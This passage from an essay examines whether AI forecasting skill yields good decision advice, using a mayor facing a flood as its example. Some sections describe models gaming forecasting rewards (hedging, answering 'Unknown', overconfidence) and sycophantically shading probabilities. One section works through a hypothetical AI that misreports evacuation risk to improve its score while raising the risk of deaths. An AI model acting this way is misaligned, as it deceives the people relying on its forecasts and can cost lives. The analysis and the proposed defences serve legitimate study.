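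In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give an answer and a probability. The model's calibration also improved on three benchmarks that involve no forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). An earlier version of the paper also reported fewer made-up answers on SimpleQA.

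This is real transfer, but it may not involve much judgment. Small models tend to state nearly maximum confidence whatever the question, so training that only taught them to state lower numbers would improve their calibration on any subject. In one of the paper's examples, a model stays wrong but learns to hedge. To show that training also taught the model which answers to doubt, a tester would have to measure discrimination on the other benchmarks too.

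Accuracy did not reliably carry over even from one kind of forecasting question to another. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on yes-or-no questions, its score on open-ended ones rose from −0.009 to 0.004, where higher is better. Training on the same number of open-ended questions raised that score to 0.086 but did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. In *FutureOmni* (2026), models that learned to forecast what happens next from audio and video got better at placing events in time, but that task is much closer to forecasting than advising a mayor is.

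Chandak and colleagues also checked coherence on questions about events up to 2028. Training cut violations of the probability rule for "A and B" by 75% on one measure, but violations of the simplest rule, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, rose by 46%. Over all ten rules, the paper's detailed results show average violations falling by 15% on that measure and 4% on another, although its main text gives 44% and 19%. In the human study, the better forecasters were also the more coherent reasoners, whereas here, training that improved forecasting did not improve coherence on every rule.

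### Why a pattern found in people may not hold for a model

Most people who forecast well presumably developed habits of careful thought long before anyone gave them a Brier score, and those habits also help them choose a doctor or settle a quarrel. A model can learn to forecast from the score alone. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), for example, trains a model that searches for its own evidence and rewards it with one minus the Brier score. Such training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps with anything else.

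Lee and colleagues argue that forecasting is especially vulnerable to this. A model can rarely solve a mathematics problem without sound intermediate steps, but it can get a good reward for a confident forecast that happens to be right. On a yes-or-no question, even bad reasoning often leads to the right answer. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that rewarding only outcomes may sometimes teach a model to rely on base rates, like the forecaster who gave every storm a 10% chance of flooding the town.

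Chandak and colleagues found one such shortcut when they tried the reward used by Damani and colleagues. Under that reward, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states its confidence honestly. A plausible guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01, hardly more than the 0 for an answer with no confidence. The model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost zero confidence about 40% of the time. Adding an extra point for every correct answer raised the value of the same guess to 0.11, and the "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The original reward was proper, but it trained the model to withhold unlikely guesses that a mayor asking what could go wrong would want to hear.

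Turtel and colleagues had the opposite problem, with a model that became far too confident. A common training method has the model answer each question several times and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose the mayor's road has a 90% chance of staying open, and the model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. If the road stays open, the 100% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.01. If it floods, the 90% forecast is better by 0.19, so the 90% forecast scores better on average. But dividing by the spread makes both gaps the same size, and because the 100% forecast scores better nine times out of ten, training pushes the model toward certainty. A model trained this way, without safeguards, put 39.3% of its forecasts in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Leaving out the division reduced this to 7.9%, though some of the model's reasoning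 then turned into gibberish or a mixture of English and Chinese.

The people who build a system can also introduce shortcuts. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a survey of bot makers in which the practice that best distinguished the more successful of the winning bots was keeping their forecasts within certain limits. This is a prudent way to protect a bot from the log score's enormous penalties, but it takes one line of code, and the mayor can't learn anything from it about the quality of the bot's other advice.

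A system can even forecast well by legitimate means without the ability that the same score would indicate in a person. De Neufville thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than ours, and he used to expect this to limit its forecasting. He now believes that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. If he is right, an AI's high score may be evidence of thoroughness, whereas a person's is partly evidence of good intuition about how things tend to go. Thoroughness would help the mayor with flood records, but it would help less with a decision that has no records to consult.

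The best reply is that shortcuts stop working when the questions are varied enough. A model that has to forecast elections, epidemics, court cases and company mergers can't rely on a separate trick for each, so reasoning well may be the easiest way to score well. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about people. Forecasters in the Good Judgment tournament who were accurate on some questions tended to be accurate on others, even though the questions were diverse, so he thinks the best forecasters' methods are general skills for finding the truth rather than "cheap hacks". Chandak's team also relies on variety. They point out in *OpenForecaster* that 81% of the questions in one popular benchmark are about sports, and that a model trained on them would probably learn about sports rather than how to forecast.

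Training on varied topics helps, but the questions have to be checked carefully. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected for training contained the answer, and *Curating the Future*, the 2026 version of their paper, reports that training on unfiltered questions made models worse by teaching them shortcuts. Even when the topics vary, someone else has chosen each question, it has a definite answer, and the model doesn't have to act on it. Hedging, capping and favoring the status quo work on almost any question of this kind. A model could become excellent at all of them without having to identify anything missing from a question, such as the nursing home.

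Findings about one model also may not hold for another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. If forecasting practice also affects models differently, a developer who wants to claim that it has improved a model's advice will have to test that model's advice.

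Tests of this kind can measure decisions directly, as *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) did for systems that predict what a camera will see after each possible action and then pick the action with the best predicted result. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 setups, by up to 30%. In a task called PushT, it closed 26% of the gap between one system's choices and those it would have made with perfect foresight, and 57% for another system. In three other tasks it closed only 3 to 19%, and in a fifth it made no detectable improvement. A system can predict most of a scene more accurately and still rank its options in the wrong order. The rate of severe mistakes fell in only 3 of the 18 setups.

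## Separating predictions from value tradeoffs in a decision

A better forecaster can also give the mayor worse advice, even if she follows it exactly. Suppose an evacuation costs the town 2 million dollars whether or not the sea comes in, and a flood that catches people at home costs L million. L leaves out damage to buildings, which happens either way. If the probability of a flood is p, staying has an expected cost of pL, so evacuating is cheaper when pL is more than 2. The mayor's action threshold is therefore:

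2/L

If L is 40 million, she should evacuate whenever the probability is above 5%.

A mayor who applied this rule to the 100 storms would have lost 10 million less by following forecaster B than by following A, even though A's Brier score (0.019) was about three times better than B's (0.06). With A's forecasts, the mayor would have evacuated for the ten storms rated at 90%, at a cost of 20 million, and lost another 40 million in the one flood to which A gave only a 1.1% chance. B gave 25 storms a 40% chance and the rest 0%, so the mayor would have paid 50 million for 25 evacuations, including one before every flood.

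The result depends on L. The costs in this table are totals for the 100 storms, in millions.

| L | Action threshold | Following A | Following B | Following C (always 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 24 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 20% | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| 30 | 6.7% | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 40 | 5% | 60 | 50 | 200 |
| 200 | 1% | 200 | 50 | 200 |

The ranking of A and B reverses at 30 million. At 200 million, even A's 1.1% is above the threshold, so the mayor evacuates for every storm and A is no more useful to her than C.

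B's advantage depends on its 0% forecasts being right. If each of those 75 storms had a 1% chance of flooding the town, there would still have been a 47% chance that none of them did. Over another 75 such storms, relying on B's 0% forecasts would cost an expected 30 million (at L = 40), making A the cheaper adviser.

L also contains a judgment about lives. Suppose a flood would kill two people who would have survived if they had left, and would cost 10 million in rescues and medical care. L is then 10 million plus twice what the town is willing to spend to save a life. A mayor who puts that figure at 5 million has an L of 20 million and does better with A, while one who puts it at 15 million has an L of 40 million and does better with B. These mayors could make the same predictions about every storm and still disagree about the value of a life. A later count can show that the predicted number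 of deaths was wrong, but nothing that happens during the storm could show that 5 million or 15 million was the wrong figure. The cost of evacuating also depends on a judgment about lives, because it should include something for the nursing home residents who might not survive the bus ride.

### What a Brier score averages

The Brier score ranks A first because it accounts for many decisions besides this mayor's. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, illustrates the connection between the score and decisions with Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 unit with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with it and nothing without it. She should take it when her credence in rain is above 40%. Credences of 41% and 99% both lead her to take it, so they are equally useful for this decision.

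To compare decisions with different stakes, Levinstein subtracts the loss that Alice can't avoid (1 if it rains) and divides each remaining loss by their sum. The loss is then 2/5 for carrying an umbrella needlessly and 3/5 for getting soaked. Any choice between acting and not acting can take this form. With a threshold of c, the loss is c for acting needlessly and 1 − c for failing to act when the event happens. For a mayor with a 5% threshold, the loss is 0.05 for a needless evacuation and 0.95 for a missed flood.

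The Brier score is twice this loss, averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The proof takes two lines, one for each outcome:

- If the event doesn't happen, people who trust a forecast of p act needlessly at every threshold below p. Their average loss is ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2.
- If the event happens, people fail to act at every threshold from p upward. Their average loss is ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2.

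Doubling these gives p² and (1 − p)², the Brier scores for the two outcomes. Mark Schervish proved more generally, in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), that apart from technical exceptions, every proper score is a weighted average of such losses, and that the scores differ only in how much weight they put on each threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces the result for the Brier score to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

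A's advice produces a lower loss than B's at every threshold between 6.7% and 90%, so A's average loss across thresholds is much lower. But the mayor's threshold is 5%, where A's loss per storm is 0.01 and B's is 0.0075.

The average may also suit her badly because it treats every threshold as if the same amount were at stake. In Levinstein's form, the two possible losses always add up to 1. For a town whose evacuations cost 2 million, they add up to 4 million at a threshold of 50% and 40 million at 5%, so an even average understates how much the low thresholds matter to the town.

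The log score puts more weight on extreme thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weight as 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 21 at a threshold of 5% and 4 at 50%. This doesn't change the ranking here, since A's average log score is −0.09 and B's is −0.17. For predictions of medical risk, *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes choosing the weights to fit the decisions users face. Levinstein shows how much such decisions vary. For insuring his house against fire, the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters. For a picnic, only probabilities somewhere near 50% make a difference.

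Someone who knows her threshold can skip the weights and add up what each adviser's past forecasts would have cost her. But this uses less of the information in the record. B's 10 million lead at L = 40 would disappear if A had caught one more flood, whereas the Brier score depends on how far every forecast was from the outcome. For a public leaderboard, whose readers have different thresholds, averaging evenly across thresholds is reasonable. The mayor could use that average to shortlist advisers, then compare their costs at her own threshold.

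### Prediction by machines, values by people

The mayor might hope to have the AI estimate the probabilities and decide L herself. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) build an economic model of this division in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They use "prediction" to mean estimating which state of the world is likely, and "judgment" to mean working out how good or bad each action would be in each state. Their sense of "judgment" is much narrower than the ordinary one.

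Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, the choice is obvious. If it doesn't, it needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief. In another example, a machine predicts that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Somebody still has to work out what a biopsy would be worth in each case. Agrawal and colleagues find that better prediction makes judgment more valuable, and vice versa, as long as judgment isn't too difficult. Likewise, a precise flood forecast is worth more to the mayor once she has worked out L.

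They assume that judgment takes human effort and is not itself a prediction problem because, they said, an AI could not infer what people value outside simple closed settings. That reason is weaker now, because a language model that has read the town's budgets and council minutes could make a decent guess at what the mayor would pay to save a life. A tester could score the guess against her later decisions. But the guess would be a prediction of her values, and she might reasonably want to change her mind about them when she saw the figure.

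Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes a system of government based on the same principle. Voters' representatives would define a measure of national welfare, to be calculated after the fact. It might start from national income and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Speculators would then bet on what the measure will be if a proposed policy becomes law and if it doesn't, with bets called off if their condition isn't met. If market prices clearly indicate that the policy would raise the measure, it would become law. The slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Hanson argues that governments often adopt policies that well-informed people knew were bad, and that betting markets are good at collecting what such people know. His examples include orange juice futures, which improved on official weather forecasts in Florida.

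In the mayor's town, the council would decide in calmer times how many dollars a death, an injury and a lost day's wages count for, and a betting market would then estimate which option scores best on that measure. (The next section covers the technical flaws of betting on a decision's effects.) This has the advantage of making the council state its values openly before anyone knows whom they will favor, but anything the council forgot to include would be ignored. If the measure counts only deaths and dollars, a resident's death in a flood counts the same as her death on a bus that the mayor ordered her to board. Many people think the difference matters, though some of them would realize this only during an actual evacuation.

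### Whether an expert can report only a probability

Futarchy and the economists' model both require value-free predictions. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1950s about whether anyone can make them.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments in doing science itself. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so to accept or reject one, scientists have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered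 the question in those terms.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. Suppose the evidence makes it 99% likely that the batch is safe. That might be enough for inoculating a pet monkey but not a child, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify the intended use. Accepting it would give a doctor bad advice, while rejecting it would give a vet bad advice. Always applying the strictest standard would be too strict for every less demanding use. The scientist should instead give both of them the same probability and let each decide.

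Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that to determine that a hypothesis is 99% probable is simply to accept another hypothesis, about its probability, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. He seems to be right. A forecaster who says 30% is expressing a degree of belief, and can do so without first deciding that the evidence for "30%" is good enough. Proper scoring rules depend on the same idea, since they reward a forecaster for stating its degree of belief whatever the stakes.

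Jeffrey acknowledged two difficulties with his view. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, which nobody had, and it doesn't look much like science as we know it. Textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confidence to them. He thought such problems might be fatal to his own proposal, but that Rudner's picture of the scientist would still be wrong.

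Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applies the argument to laboratory work, where scientists make many yes-or-no decisions before they have any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers for tumors. Experts have classified the same slides of female rats' livers three times, with three different results. The third time, in 1990, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and may leave the public with too little protection, while counting them all as cancer may make industry pay for rules it doesn't need. These choices are already part of the data when a regulator gets an estimate of the risk, and the regulator can't undo them.

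Douglas thinks values should only influence how much evidence scientists demand, given the consequences of each kind of mistake, and not what they see in the evidence. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened. The paper industry paid for the 1990 reading, which made dioxin look less dangerous, and the state of Maine relaxed its rules as a result. The experts may have been pleasing their client, but the official categories for rat liver growths had also changed since the earlier readings, which could explain the different result.

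A follower of Jeffrey can reply that the pathologists should have given each borderline slide a probability of being cancerous, rather than classifying it, and carried those probabilities through to the final estimate. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, defends the claim that an idealized scientist who reasons this way need not make value judgments, and Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, also defends Jeffrey's answer. The argument is good for idealized scientists, but real ones have limited money. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a single two-year study of 200 rats, and a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a 1% rise in cancer. Someone has to decide whether a better study is worth paying for, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

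### How far an AI adviser can follow Jeffrey

An AI system could come closer to Jeffrey's ideal than Dow's toxicologists did. It can easily keep a separate probability for each of 200 doubtful slides, which would be tedious for a person. It can also give the mayor and the hotel owners the same 30% probability and let them apply their own thresholds.

It can also report the break-even value of L, which shows her whether the decision depends on how she values a life. At a flood probability of 30%, evacuating is worth it if L is above 6.7 million. Rescue and medical care alone come to 10 million, so the mayor can give the order without putting a price on a life. At 6%, the break-even point is 33 million, and with two lives at risk, evacuating is worth it only if she would spend more than about 11.7 million to save each of them.

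Testers can check whether values have affected a probability estimate by asking for it again with only the stakes or the user's wishes changed. If the AI gives a 30% chance of a flood to a mayor who sounds relaxed and 15% to one who dreads canceling the summer festival, something other than the weather is affecting the forecast. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, raising the penalty for errors barely changed models' stated confidence, which is somewhat reassuring about stakes. However, the models were answering exam questions, and no user wanted a particular answer.

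Researchers have begun to test whether hopes influence models' predictions. *OptimismBench* (2026) gives models short stories about other people, asks how likely an outcome is, and checks whether the answers differ for desirable and undesirable outcomes. It instructs the model to ignore whether the outcome would be good or bad, so even a model that passed might be biased in ordinary conversation, where nobody gives that instruction. *BASIL* (2025) uses models' stated probabilities to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. This is closer to the mayor's situation, because an adviser might adjust a probability to suit her without mentioning her wishes.

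A number that passed all these tests would still depend on earlier choices about values. Machine learning works by reducing errors, and somebody has to decide how much each kind of error counts, even if the decision is to count them all equally. The Prindle Institute (2021), describing work by the philosopher Koray Karaca, points out that this leaves moral judgments to the person who builds the model. With unlimited data, the weighting would hardly matter for a model that learns probabilities, because reporting the true probabilities gets the best expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule. Real models have limited data and have to be less accurate somewhere. A developer choosing between models like A and B is therefore choosing which towns to serve well, even though both models are calibrated and neither model's forecasts are skewed to please anyone.

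The bigger obstacle is that people rarely ask for a probability. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, imagines a pedestrian who sees a truck coming and asks an expert whether there is time to cross. To answer this seemingly factual question with a yes or no, the expert has to weigh being hit by the truck against getting across the street, and the pedestrian never learns how the expert weighed them. If the mayor asks the AI whether it is safe to stay, she likewise leaves the value tradeoff to the AI.

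Asking the AI about many storms can reveal its hidden tradeoff. Suppose it says "safe to stay" whenever it separately puts the chance of the town flooding below 15%, and "evacuate" otherwise. It is then advising her as if L were 13.3 million. With 10 million in other costs and two deaths, that values each life at about 1.7 million, which she would probably have rejected if the AI had said it openly.

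Smolin and Wilder inferred models' thresholds in a similar way. They caution that a model doesn't necessarily estimate a probability and then apply a decision rule, though more capable models behave more as if they do. Their prompts also specified the tradeoff, whereas a mayor who asks only whether it is safe hasn't specified one, so the model's answer has to rest on a tradeoff she didn't choose.

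An AI's wording can mislead the mayor even when its numbers are good. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models take expressions of probability to mean higher probabilities than people do. If a model calls a flood "unlikely", the mayor may therefore assume a lower probability than the model's estimate, which could put her on the wrong side of a 5% threshold. Stating the number avoids this problem but may create another. In *Medical AI, inductive risk and the communication of uncertainty*, Birch discusses AI systems that look for signs of awareness in brain-injured patients who can't respond outwardly. These systems raise many false alarms, and Birch argues that simply giving the patient's family the error rate doesn't solve the problem, partly because it may confuse them. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele similarly argues that scientists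 who advise governments have to make value judgments for practical reasons, even if an ideal scientist could avoid them.

Winsberg doubts that the mayor could solve this by telling the adviser what she values. People's values are a huge set of preferences among detailed outcomes, not a short list of good things. A faulty belt buckle is embarrassing in a classroom and deadly on a mountain, and L likewise stands for many different nights. He adds that people often can't tell how much of a decision came from their beliefs and how much from their values. This is a strong objection to a form that the mayor fills in once, but a weaker one to an AI that can ask her whenever a tradeoff turns out to matter, such as whether a 2% risk to one frail resident is worth taking to spare 40 others a night in a gymnasium. There would still be far more of these tradeoffs than she has time for, so the AI would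 have to decide which ones to raise.

### Disputes about ends

In some disputes, everyone could accept the same forecasts and still disagree. Winsberg's examples from the Covid pandemic are how much more important saving lives was than children's education, and how much liberty was worth giving up to delay the spread of the virus. Models could estimate how many deaths a school closure would prevent and how much learning children would lose, but even with perfect estimates, people would still have had to decide how much lost learning was acceptable to prevent those deaths.

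Suppose a perfect forecaster tells the mayor that if she orders the nursing home evacuated by bus, one resident, who has begged to stay, will die on the road, and that if she doesn't, two others will drown. Some people would give the order because one fewer person would die. Others would say that she has no right to force a woman onto a bus that will kill her. Better forecasting can't settle this disagreement, because both sides already know what will happen under each choice and would give the same answers to every question in a forecasting tournament.

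Queloz (2025) thinks such conflicts limit how much practical deliberation we can leave to language models. Truths about the physical world fit together, so a model can check one against another and fill in gaps. Values often conflict, and Queloz argues that where they don't form a system, people have to play a larger part in deciding. An AI could still help the mayor a good deal. It could set out both positions fairly, or notice that she had let a competent resident refuse evacuation two years ago. It might even suggest sending an ambulance crew with the bus, so that nobody has to die, but she couldn't tell from a record of accurate probabilities whether to expect such a suggestion.

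## Forecasting rare events and the effects of actions

A mayor who has decided how much each outcome matters still needs to forecast the probability of a disaster that may never have struck her town, and what each of her options would do. Ordinary tests barely measure skill at either kind of forecast, because test sets contain few disasters and nobody sees the results of options that weren't taken.

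### Disasters that hardly ever happen in a test

A forecaster who says 0% gets a perfect Brier score whenever the disaster does not occur, as forecaster B did on 75 of the 100 storms. If each storm has a 1% chance of sending the sea over the wall, it takes 299 independent storms to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flood.

The Brier score also hardly penalizes errors among small probabilities. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% worsens the expected score by only 0.00008, and a forecast of 5% worsens it by 0.0016. For a mayor who acts only if the risk is at least 0.5%, the first error is the dangerous one, because it would persuade her to stay. The log score is stricter near 0%, so its expected penalties for the two errors are proportionally much closer, at 0.020 and 0.036 bits.

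A tester can't solve this by keeping only the storms that caused floods. On that selection, the forecaster who always predicts disaster looks best.

### Deaths given evacuation and deaths caused by evacuation

Conditional forecasts seem to be what the mayor needs for comparing her options. Suppose an AI has studied 100 past storms on similar coasts and forecasts 2.6 deaths if a town evacuates and 0.5 if it stays. Both forecasts could be perfectly accurate, and she could still be wrong to stay, because mayors order evacuations before the worst storms. The record might look like this:

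| | Towns that evacuated | Towns that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe storms | 16 storms, 3 deaths each | 4 storms, 10 deaths each |
| Mild storms | 4 storms, 1 death each | 76 storms, no deaths |
| Average deaths per storm | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Evacuating saved seven lives in a severe storm and cost one in a mild storm. The averages hide this because most evacuations came before severe storms. To estimate what evacuation causes, the AI can adjust for severity by working out the deaths for each kind of storm and weighting them by how common that kind is:

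- If every town evacuated: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 deaths per storm
- If every town stayed: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.0 deaths per storm

Evacuating now looks better on average. The mayor should base tonight's decision on the probability that her storm is severe. If only deaths matter, she should evacuate when that probability is above one in eight.

Statisticians write the unadjusted quantity as P(Y | X), the probability of Y in cases where X happened. They write the causal quantity as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. Adjustment turns the first into the second only if it covers everything that influenced both the decision and the deaths. If mayors also evacuated towns with cracked sea walls, and nobody recorded the cracks, evacuation will still look worse than it is. Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. Comparing only storms in which the same number of people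 were at home when the water came would hide most of the benefit of evacuating, because evacuation works mainly by reducing that number.

Alexander gives a political version of the problem. A bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue afterwards, so "the economy will be bad if the Democrats win" could be true even if their winning does no harm. Experts he spoke to suggested adding more variables to the forecast. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster, but forecasting them all with an AI may only cost more money. He knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies of how well it works. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a commercial forecasting system, separates conditional forecasts from forecasts of an action's effects by directing users to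 a different tool when they control the condition.

AI systems may have trouble with conditional questions even when those questions don't involve causation. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not entirely understand the concept. He gives no figures. The systems have improved since, but the experts he spoke to still thought them worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

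### When the forecast chooses the action

Another problem arises if the mayor follows the forecasts and rewards the forecaster for accuracy. Suppose an AI believes there is a 40% chance that somebody dies if the town evacuates, and a 95% chance if it stays. If it reports this honestly, the mayor evacuates the town, and the AI's expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. If it instead claims that evacuation carries a 99% chance of a death, the town stays, and the AI's honest 95% forecast for staying has an expected score of 0.0475. Nobody can check the false forecast, because the evacuation doesn't happen. The AI would therefore get a much better score by steering the town toward the more predictable outcome, even though somebody is more likely to die.

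*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) analyzes this kind of manipulation. Such manipulation threatens any decision market, where prices determine which option someone takes, including those in Hanson's futarchy. Decision markets also face the problem of the severe storms. If traders expect an evacuation order only when the storm is bad, the price of "deaths if we evacuate" will be high for that reason alone.

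*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows what is needed to make honest reporting the AI's best strategy. The decision maker must take every option with some probability, however bad it looks, and divide each score by the probability of taking that option. Suppose the mayor takes the option that looks better with probability 99% and the other with probability 1%. When she takes the 1% option, its score is multiplied by 100, so the AI's expected total is the sum of its expected scores on both options, whichever she prefers. Honest reports give 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.29. The lie about evacuation raises the total to 0.64. Lower scores are better, so the AI no longer gains by lying.

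Randomizing would also help show what evacuations cause, since evacuations ordered by lottery would not be concentrated before the worst storms. Medical trials assign treatments at random for the same reason. But the mayor would have to keep people in the path of a flood on one in every hundred nights when she believed they should leave. She could lower the probability to one in a million, but then she would have to multiply the scores from those rare nights by a million, and no forecaster could bear the penalties. The scheme could work for choosing between two advertisements, but it is hardly suitable for ordering evacuations.

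An AI whose developer scores it only on events it can't influence has no incentive to change outcomes to improve its score. It could gain that incentive if the developer trained it on the results of its own advice.

### Replaying the same world a thousand times

In a computer game, a researcher can save the game and rerun it from that point, with or without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) uses this to test forecasting in Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. The game's built-in players ran five civilizations to turn 60. Language models then read a report on the state of the game world and answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical questions about later turns, such as how much gold a civilization would have.

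That version compared each forecast with a single continuation of the game and included only two interventions: changing a civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.360 on questions about the new republic, worse than always answering 50%, and 0.169 without the change. Its score stayed at about 0.169 when the prompt used conditional wording but no intervention had been made, so the wording did not explain the worse score. Lee and colleagues describe these interventions as demonstrations rather than a full test.

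In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a much larger version in a second paper called *ForecastBench-Sim*. They replayed each saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city burned in 15 replays, its true probability of burning was about 1.5%, and they could score a forecast against that probability instead of a single yes-or-no outcome. They tested 24 models, from Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable, mostly at the lowest reasoning setting available.

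The questions about rare events came from simulations in Micropolis, the open-source release of the original *SimCity*, run with disasters switched on and no player. Of the 3,000 questions about 15 cities, 940 concerned events that happened in at least one replay but no more than 5% of them. Every model overestimated these events. Their true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Sixteen models did better than a baseline that used how often the same event happened in other cities. None did better than a constant forecast of 5%, though that baseline had an unfair advantage because it was set with the knowledge that all the probabilities were between 0 and 5%. A mayor who ordered an evacuation whenever a model's forecast reached 5% would have ordered many needless ones.

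The size of the bias depended on the prompt. In a smaller experiment with eight models, the average error on rare events was 0.241 bits when each prompt contained one question and 0.100 bits when it contained 50. This was partly because GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 65% to about a quarter of the single questions, a number that appeared in the prompt's formatting example.

A forecaster can also score well on rare events by giving low probabilities to everything. In Freeciv, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of the 24 models on rare events but 22nd on events with probabilities between 5% and 95%. On 50 events that happened in at least 95% of the replays, every model did worse than a forecaster who always said 50%. Models that ranked high on rare events in Freeciv tended to rank low on ordinary ones (a correlation of −0.70), though the two rankings agreed well in Micropolis (0.76). Tests should therefore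 include near-certain events as well as rare ones.

Lee and colleagues tested conditional forecasts by asking models a question about a game of Freeciv, telling them one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization would lose three cities, and asking again. When the fact mattered, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But on average they moved by 17 percentage points when the true probability had changed by only 7, and just 7 of the 24 models became more accurate overall. Most of the remaining error arose because the models did not know well enough how the game usually goes, and had little to do with the new fact. A forecaster who knew the original probability and ignored the new fact would have had a squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.119 for the average model.

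### Predicting what an action will do

The same paper tested how well models predicted new infections in four simulated outbreaks, each among 5,000 people, with and without a vaccination campaign on day 21. In one outbreak, the typical number of new infections by day 60 was 3,128 without vaccination, 2,051 if a quarter of people got the vaccine, and 162 if 90% did. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. However, only 7 of 24 did better on the unvaccinated outbreaks than standard epidemic equations calculated from the same report. Lee and colleagues point out that they scored the predicted number of infections, not the predicted difference the vaccine made.

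Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, did score the difference. Their test, from October 2026, covers 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven models. At a saved point in the game, they changed one thing, such as a civilization's treasury or its attitude toward a neighbor, then ran the changed and unchanged games forward. They also made placebo changes that should have had almost no effect. Their measure of how well a model predicts the size of effects is:

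1 − (sum of |predicted effect − true effect|) / (sum of |true effect|)

A forecaster scores 1 for predicting every effect exactly, 0 for always predicting no effect, and −1 for predicting every effect in the right direction but at three times its true size.

In the main setting, every model scored below zero, meaning that its estimates were less accurate than assuming that no action had any effect. Claude Opus 5 did best, with −0.08, and nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3. Most predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real change.

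Missing knowledge explains part of this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own, but +0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. Even an ideal forecaster would have scored only about 0.39, because the two runs of each game differed by chance. The mayor's AI might similarly overestimate what an evacuation order would achieve unless it had records of how many people obeyed earlier ones.

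Models that were good at ordinary forecasting were not always good at predicting the effects of actions. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities such as population and second best at predicting the size of effects, but it was among the weaker models at predicting their direction. Four models also advised another AI that was playing the game. Kimi K3 had the best ordinary forecasting score of the four, but it was the only one whose advice led to a lower average score than the player got by reviewing its own plan. Advice from Sol and Opus, which were better at predicting the direction of effects, raised the score by 1.40 and 1.28 points. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but few other experiments directly compare forecasting scores with the value of a model's advice.

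### Whether stronger models do worse when trends break

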